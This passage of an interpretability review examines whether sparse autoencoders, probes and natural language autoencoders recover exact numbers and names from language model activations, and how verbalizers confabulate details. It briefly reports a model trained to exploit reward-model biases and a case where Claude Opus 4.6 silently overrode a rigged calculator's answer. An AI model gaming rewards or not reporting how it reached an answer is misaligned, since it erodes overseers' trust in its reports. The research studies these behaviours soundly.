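The strength of the period-10 pattern depends only on $A$. When $B$ is small, numbers with the same last digit form tight groups that a linear probe can separate. Increasing $B$ spreads the groups until they overlap, without weakening the pattern. Fu and colleagues could read the remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly in pretrained models with 124 million to 671 billion parameters, so the LSTM's problem doesn't seem to affect current language models.

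### Covering a curve with features

An SAE could reproduce a circle exactly using four features that point right, up, left and down, with at most two active at a time. But the encoded value would then depend on the ratio of the two features' strengths. Knowing which two were active would narrow a number on the period-100 circle only to about 25 values.

The sparsity penalty also discourages this solution. As with absorption, one feature pointing at a value is penalized less than two that add up to it, so training favors features for narrower ranges of values, as Michaud and colleagues saw with points on a circle.

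Suppose 100 values are evenly spaced around a circle, and ten features each cover ten neighbouring values, with only one feature active at a time. A feature misses $\sin^2 18^\circ \approx 9.5\%$ of the squared radius at the edge of its range, 18 degrees from its direction. That is about 24 times the squared distance between neighbouring values. The feature's strength doesn't identify the value either, because it is the same for values equally far above and below the middle of the range. Overlapping features could remove the ambiguity, but then the readout has to combine them.

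In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) tested whether five types of SAE, trained on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, represent a whole curve with a small, fixed group of features. They examined curves for years, temperatures, weekdays and other ordered concepts, and found no SAE that did so. Instead, many partly redundant features each covered a limited range, and the reconstruction kept improving as the researchers added features, even when they used far more than the curve had dimensions.

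Most of the SAEs had features for the last digit of a year, active every ten years, and other features for the decade. Together, a feature for years ending in 2 and one for the 1990s would identify 1992. This is the best evidence that an SAE trained on general text can represent an exact number by combining features it also uses for other numbers. But Bhalla and colleagues only plotted how strongly the features activated, and did not measure how often the year could be recovered from them. Years are also much more common than most amounts of money.

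They also argue that a good reconstruction must preserve the curve, even if no single feature shows it. It must preserve the overall shape, but they included SAEs that left up to 15% of the variance unexplained, and even a tiny error in the wrong direction can change a number. Running the four-way probe comparison on numbers would show how often this happens.

Some of these apparent curves may not be curves. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) disputes the claim that weekdays are represented in a circle. It takes natural passages that end in a weekday and substitutes each of the seven days, to check whether activations that seem to lie between two days have moved around the circle or only shifted with the context. An SAE could represent separate spokes more easily than a ring, but the test concerns weekdays and may not apply to numbers.

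### Features for the last digit

Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) had earlier found features for last digits directly. In *Successor Heads*, they studied attention heads that raise the score of the next item in a sequence, such as "13" after "12" or "March" after "February". They trained SAEs with 512 features on the output of the first layer's MLP in Pythia-1.4B, which one such head receives as input.

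For each number below 100, Gould and colleagues found the feature whose removal most reduced the head's score for the next number. Numbers with the same last digit often shared this feature. On average, 58.5% of the numbers ending in a given digit shared the most common feature for that digit. They call these modulo-10 features, since the last digit is the remainder after division by 10. The feature for 2 is present in "2", "32" and "172", and also in "second" and "February".

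A linear probe trained separately to predict the last digit learned directions similar to the features, with an average cosine similarity of 0.71. It also gave the right remainder for 94 of 102 other tokens, such as number words, months and Roman numerals. When Gould and colleagues subtracted the feature for 5 from "fifth" and added the one for 7, the head predicted "eighth". When the new digit was larger than the old one, such exchanges worked in 89% of cases for the numbers 20 to 29 and 53% for months. They worked much less often when the new digit was smaller, and they did not work for weekdays or letters.

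This is a favourable case because the SAEs were trained mostly on the numbers from 0 to 500, so a feature for one last digit was useful on nearly a tenth of the data. In ordinary text, numbers are a small share of the tokens, and the same feature would be much less useful. The SAEs also reconstructed the output of a single MLP, not the residual stream, for tokens presented without context. Even a perfect set of modulo-10 features would leave 100 possibilities for a number below 1,000.

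### Numbers earlier in the text

Almost all of these accuracies come from the number's own tokens. Reading "412" at "Lyon", six words later, is a different task.

In the closest test of exact recovery, Štefánik and colleagues tried to read every group of digits in a long number from the activation at its last group, using a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. They recovered the group just before it 99% of the time, but accuracy fell quickly for numbers of more than three groups and was close to zero for the fifth group back. TunedLens, a general tool for turning activations into tokens, reached only about 50% and failed beyond two groups, so a poor readout method can miss digits that the activation still contains.

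Models also move separate numbers to a later position when a task requires it. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that attention heads in layers 9 to 14 of GPT-J bring both numbers of a sum to its last token, where later layers combine them. Similarly, Yuchi and colleagues found that, at the end of a question about which of two numbers is larger, a linear classifier could pick the larger one 94% to 99% of the time, although the same models answered correctly only 50% to 70% of the time. The classifier recovers the order of the two numbers but not their values.

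A number that a probe finds at a later position may not appear in the text. Zhu and colleagues found that models store the results of calculations in much the same way as numbers in the input. After "412 + 413 =", for example, a probe might find 825, the model's answer.

The sentence about Maria Okafor contains no calculation, and a later layer can retrieve the amount by attending to "412" again. No published study seems to have measured how often a probe can recover an exact number from the activation at a later word of ordinary text, or from a sparse code at either the number or a later word. Such a test should score size and digits separately, because a code at "Lyon" that recorded only "about 400 euros" would give the approximate size but not the exact digits.

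## What written descriptions of activations get right and wrong

A verbalizer turns an activation directly into sentences. Given the activation at "Lyon", it might write that a woman named Maria Ojo paid 380 euros to a clinic, getting the topic and the kinds of detail right but the surname and the amount wrong. Several studies from 2026 found that such errors are common. Nearly all of them used activations rather than sparse codes, so they mainly show what a readout can lose or invent.

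### How a natural language autoencoder works

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a verbalizer that learns from reconstruction error, as an SAE does. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) uses three copies of one language model. The first is the target model, which reads a text and supplies an activation $a$ from a middle-to-late layer, scaled to length one. The second copy, the verbalizer, receives a fixed prompt in which $a$ replaces the embedding of one token, and writes a description $z$ of a few short passages. The third copy, the reconstructor, sees only the description and has to rebuild the activation from it. Training makes this error small:

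$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert a - R(z) \rVert_2^2,$$

where $R(z)$ is the reconstructor's output.

An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never received a mid-layer activation as an input embedding. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both copies on activations paired with Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of many text snippets. After this training, the copies explained 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations.

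The next stage of training used reinforcement learning, which makes outputs with high scores more likely. In the version for open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones that lead to smaller reconstruction errors more likely. The reconstructor trains on the same descriptions, and a penalty keeps the verbalizer close to its earlier style. The finished NLAs explained 60% to 80% of the variance.

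Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that this objective only requires a description to identify the activation, which a false description can do. If the verbalizer wrote "Ojo" whenever the text contained "Okafor", the reconstructor could learn the substitution and reconstruct the activation just as accurately.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so the information doesn't seem to depend on the exact wording. But paraphrases and translations normally keep names, so this test would miss a wrong name that the descriptions use consistently.

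### Text and sparse codes as bottlenecks

An SAE can identify a rare surname only through a feature for that name or a combination of shared features, while a written description can spell out "Okafor" in a few tokens. Text can also express ideas that have no feature in the SAE's dictionary. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared the two methods on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit supposed biases in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. The SAE had features for individual biases, such as one for chocolate in recipes, but none for the general idea of reward-model bias. The NLA's descriptions mentioned that idea and sometimes the fictional study behind it. However, the NLA started as a copy of the same model, so it already contained some of this knowledge.

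An SAE's encoder is a simple fixed function, so it can add much less information of its own than a verbalizer, which is a whole language model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a verbalizer could draw inferences that go beyond the activation. They also can't tell which part of an activation led to a particular statement.

SAE features generally supported the claims in NLA descriptions, although the claims were often more specific than the features. A feature for surnames would be consistent with both "Maria Okafor" and "Maria Ojo", so agreement with the features is better evidence that a description has the right topic than that it has the right name.

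### Measuring confabulation

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured how often descriptions make claims that the source text doesn't support. The language model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash compared each description with the text up to the point of the activation. It split the description into single claims and labelled each one supported, contradicted or unsupported. It had to quote the source for the first two labels. Claims about upcoming text or the model's hidden computation didn't count.

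Assertion risk is the share of a description's claims that are contradicted or unsupported. Token coverage is the share of the description's tokens that those claims take up. Suppose a description of the Okafor sentence makes four claims: the payer was Maria Ojo, the amount was 380 euros, the recipient was a clinic, and the place was Lyon. The first two are false, so the assertion risk is 50%.

Lek and colleagues tested the four open-model NLAs that Anthropic released. They also retrained NLAs for three models with the same method. Each cell gives assertion risk, then token coverage. The last column shows Flow-NLA, a variant of the method.

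| Target model | Released | Retrained | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6%, 74.8% | 83.7%, 68.3% | 71.9%, 54.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 83.1%, 67.5% | 77.8%, 44.2% | 60.8%, 33.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.3%, 55.4% | – | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76.4%, 56.9% | – | – |
| Apertus v1.5 8B | – | 81.3%, 41.5% | 72.8%, 38.9% |

For every standard NLA, at least three quarters of the claims were unsupported or false. But a different judge, who saw only the description and a list of possible answers, correctly identified properties of the source text 78% to 86% of the time and picked the true continuation out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time. Choosing from a list is much easier than writing the right name unprompted, and a description that gets the topic right is often enough to choose correctly.

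In one example, the description gets the topic right but the name wrong. The source text says that Jonn Hart is a stage name and that "his real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell". The description correctly says that the final clause gives a man's real name, but lists "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". Two of these end in "ell", like "Grizzell", so the activation may have conveyed the last piece of the surname without the rest.

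Lek and colleagues also tested for more specific information, using pairs of similar texts that give different answers to the same question. For example, "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book" give different answers to the question of who lent the book. The right description raised the judge's log-probability for the correct answer by 0.19 to 0.29 nats before reinforcement learning and by 0.31 to 0.49 nats later. Going from 50% probability to certainty would raise it by 0.69 nats. The descriptions therefore contained some information beyond the bag of words, although not every pair tested binding.

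### Does training make it worse?

The confabulation index rose as reconstruction improved, with correlations of 0.78 for Qwen, 0.96 for Gemma and 0.90 for Apertus. The index averages assertion risk with the number of writing defects, so part of its rise is due to worse writing, but assertion risk itself also rose. A correlation over one training run is weak evidence of a cause, because anything that changes steadily during training will correlate with reconstruction.

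Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a roughly constant rate of false claims in their Claude models. The two studies used different models and judges, and nobody seems to have tested which difference matters.

Lek and colleagues suggest that the reward itself is part of the problem. If $\mu(z)$ is the average of all activations that could lead to the description $z$, the smallest expected error is

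$$2 - 2\lVert \mu(z) \rVert_2.$$

Information that leaves this average unchanged does not reduce the error. For example, suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The description "horizontal" rules out half of the possibilities, but the average is zero with or without it, so the error stays at 2.

Flow-NLA gives the reconstructor the description and a noisy copy of the activation, and the reconstructor has to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between "right" and "up", including the word "horizontal" earns a reward because it points to "right". Flow-NLA was about as useful to the judges and had a lower assertion risk on all three models. Lek and colleagues caution that differences in how they ran the models limit how much of this they can attribute to the new reward. They also give no breakdown by names, numbers and dates, so Flow-NLA may have written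 more correct names or just fewer names.

### Themes, names and details

The closest thing to such a breakdown comes from Anthropic's NLA for Claude Opus 4.6. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 sort the claims in its descriptions into themes, named entities and specific details such as quotations. According to *How robust are natural language autoencoders to initialization?* (Zhang and Turner, 2026), 64% of the claims about themes were true, compared with 28% for entities and 24% for details. For instance, the description for a text about Korean historical records named the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real source that the text didn't mention.

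Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a shorter account for general readers, calls wrong descriptions the method's most important limitation and recommends reading the descriptions for themes. It also notes that the NLA writes hundreds of tokens for each activation, so checking every position in a long text takes a lot of compute.

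The descriptions can still get specific numbers right. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 used a calculator rigged to return 492 for a problem whose answer was 491, and reported 491 without comment. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had already worked out 491 and relied on that answer. A separate analysis with sparse features supported this, since a feature for numbers ending in 91 was active before the calculator ran. However, the model was about to use this number, unlike the 412 euros at "Lyon".

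### Good reconstruction from false descriptions

Zhang and Turner trained NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B to test how much an NLA depends on the summaries it first learns from. In one run, every summary ended with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage. Reinforcement learning removed this within 100 steps, probably because the sentence used up tokens without helping the reconstructor.

In another run, Claude wrote deliberately false summaries. The NLA from this run explained 33% of the variance before reinforcement learning and 68% after it, compared with 61% and 70% for the normal NLA. Yet after reinforcement learning, a judge rated only 0.7% of the first NLA's claims as plausible, compared with 7.6% for the normal NLA, which had started at 21%. So descriptions can give almost equally good reconstructions even when their shares of plausible claims differ about tenfold.

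A few correct words may account for most of how well a description reconstructs an activation. Claude nearly always quoted the last token correctly, even in the false summaries, and an NLA trained only on the paragraph about the last token explained 67% of the variance. A description of "Lyon" could therefore reconstruct much of the activation by naming the current token and a rough topic, whatever surname it gave.

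*Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation*, an unreviewed post from 2026, seems to suggest the opposite. It describes an NLA for Qwen 3.6-27B in which about 90% of the names, numbers and quotations had no support in the source. Replacing these details with others of the same kind lowered the explained share of variance by 0.219, while replacing topics and style lowered it by only 0.072. The reconstructor therefore used the details, even though most were false. Part of the effect may come from quotations of the last token, which would also count as details.

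False names can help reconstruction because they resemble the true ones. If "Ojo" is closer to "Okafor" than "Smith" would be, it gives the reconstructor some information about the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that deleting true claims hurt reconstruction most, followed by false but related claims, then unrelated ones.

The post then describes further training with an added reward for the share of names and numbers in the description that also appear in the source. After 800 more steps, this share had risen from 12% to 42%, and reconstruction was as good as before. This suggests that the verbalizer could already have written more true details, but the original reward did little to encourage them. However, the verbalizer could also raise the share by leaving out uncertain names, and the post doesn't report how many of the source's names appeared in the descriptions.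 The new reward also uses the source text, so training may have improved the verbalizer's guesses about the text as well as its reading of the activations.

### Gist and detail

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) scores gist and detail separately. Its method, AVPO, reconstructs a text from the activation at the text's last token. A separate model then uses only the reconstruction to answer one question about the gist and one about a detail. The test set has 1,560 texts of at most 64 tokens. AVPO first learns to reproduce the source text, then trains on pairs of better and worse reconstructions, ranked by a score that includes answers to both kinds of question and the overlap in names and numbers.

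The table shows results for the best layer of Llama 3.1 8B. The first three methods answer questions about the activation directly.

| Method | Gist | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Activation Oracle | 0.380 | 0.465 |
| LatentQA | 0.422 | 0.527 |
| UAV | 0.454 | 0.531 |
| AVPO, before ranking | 0.415 | 0.500 |
| AVPO, after four rounds | 0.593 | 0.624 |

Detail scores are higher than gist scores here, the opposite of what Anthropic's figures would suggest. But the two kinds of question may not be equally hard. A question such as "Who hosted the awards?" already reveals the topic and narrows the answer to a person. Many of the details are also not names, and the texts are much shorter than most documents.

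The improvement within AVPO is more informative because the activations were the same before and after the four rounds. The earlier version had therefore missed details that a better readout could recover, although some of the improvement may come from better guessing. The rounds also raised the share of highly repetitive outputs from 0.6% to 28%. Zhao and colleagues also report that AVPO invents patient names in clinical summaries far less often than verbalizers trained on questions, which would help a reader even if the true names were still missing.

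### The activation or the verbalizer's own knowledge

A verbalizer can also answer correctly without reading much from the activation. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* They asked factual questions, such as what a country's currency is, and compared two verbalization methods with the same language model given only the input text and the question.

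With Llama 3.1 8B, the text alone led to the right answer 64% of the time on average. LIT, which reads the activations at all positions, also reached 64%, and Patchscopes, which reads one activation, reached 38%. With Ministral 8B, the figures were 68% for the text alone, 61% for LIT and 27% for Patchscopes. If the activation at "United States" identifies the country, the verbalizer can supply "dollar" from what it learned in training.

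When the goal is to recover words, it is fine for the activation to reveal the input text, but the verbalizer's additions are a problem. In a controlled test where the verbalizer and the target model knew different facts, Li and colleagues found that the verbalizer's answers often reflected its own knowledge. They didn't test NLAs, but an NLA's verbalizer could fill gaps in the same way. For example, a description containing "Lyon" and "clinic" might correctly add "France" but also add a common French surname that is wrong.

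### Descriptions that start from features

Written labels are another way to turn a sparse code into words. *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* (2025), by Paulo and Belrose of EleutherAI, tested how much these labels preserve. They gave a language model each feature's label and a text, asked it to predict how active the feature would be, and used the predictions in place of the encoder's output. This worsened the target model's predictions about as much as replacing the reconstruction with zeros. Either the labels left out most of what the target model needed, or the language model was poor at predicting feature activity from them.

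Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, generate labels from a feature's decoder direction, without any example texts. They add the direction to the activations $h$ of a language model that is reading a short prompt:

$$h' = h + \alpha\, \bar{n}\, \hat{v},$$

where $\hat{v}$ is the direction scaled to length one, $\bar{n}$ is the average length of the activations, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. They train the layers after this point to write the feature's label, using up to 48,000 existing labels that another language model judged to be good.

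For layer 16 of Gemma 3 27B, the new labels agreed with the existing ones for 56% of randomly sampled features that met the strictest standard. Agreement was 80.5% for similar features from the beginning of the dictionary. Early features in a Matryoshka SAE like this one have to be useful even in the smallest dictionary, so they are probably broader or more common, which may make them easier to describe. Agreement was much lower in late layers and smaller models. Agreement doesn't show that a label is correct, because the existing labels come from example texts and can be wrong themselves.

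Even a perfect label for a general surname feature would just be "surnames". Meng and colleagues report that adding several directions at once produces a description that combines their meanings. Someone could add all the features active at "Lyon", weighted by their strengths, but it's unclear whether the resulting description would name anyone.

### Separating the causes of wrong details

A wrong surname can have three causes: the activation has no readable trace of the name, the reward for getting it right is too small, or the verbalizer fills in a plausible name. The exact-recovery results show that, in theory, the name isn't completely absent from the activation, but its trace may be too faint to read in practice.

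Training a probe on the activations that the verbalizer describes wrongly would test whether the name can be read from them. AVPO's gains suggest that some of the missing details can be read from the activations.

Changing the reward while keeping the activations fixed tests the second cause. The fact-checking reward is the best example of this so far, but it needs a measure of how many true names appear in the descriptions and a test on texts outside its training data. The standard reward gives little for getting the exact name or number right if similar names, or neighbouring numbers such as 412 and 413, have similar activations.

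To test for the third cause, researchers could change only the surname in the source text and see whether the description changes with it. If the verbalizer writes "Ojo" for both "Okafor" and "Petrov", the name comes from the verbalizer's habits. Sampling several descriptions of one activation would also help, because an invented name is more likely to vary. The initial summaries may encourage invention because Claude could quote details from the full text when writing them. The verbalizer therefore learns to write details whether or not it can read them from the activation.

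None of these studies shows how many names an SAE loses. To measure this, researchers could use a verbalizer to describe both the original activation $a$ and the SAE's reconstruction $\hat{a}$, then compare how many true names appear in each set of descriptions. They would have to train a verbalizer on reconstructions as well, since one trained only on original activations might fail on reconstructions just because they are unfamiliar. Testing the sparse code would still require a separate probe.
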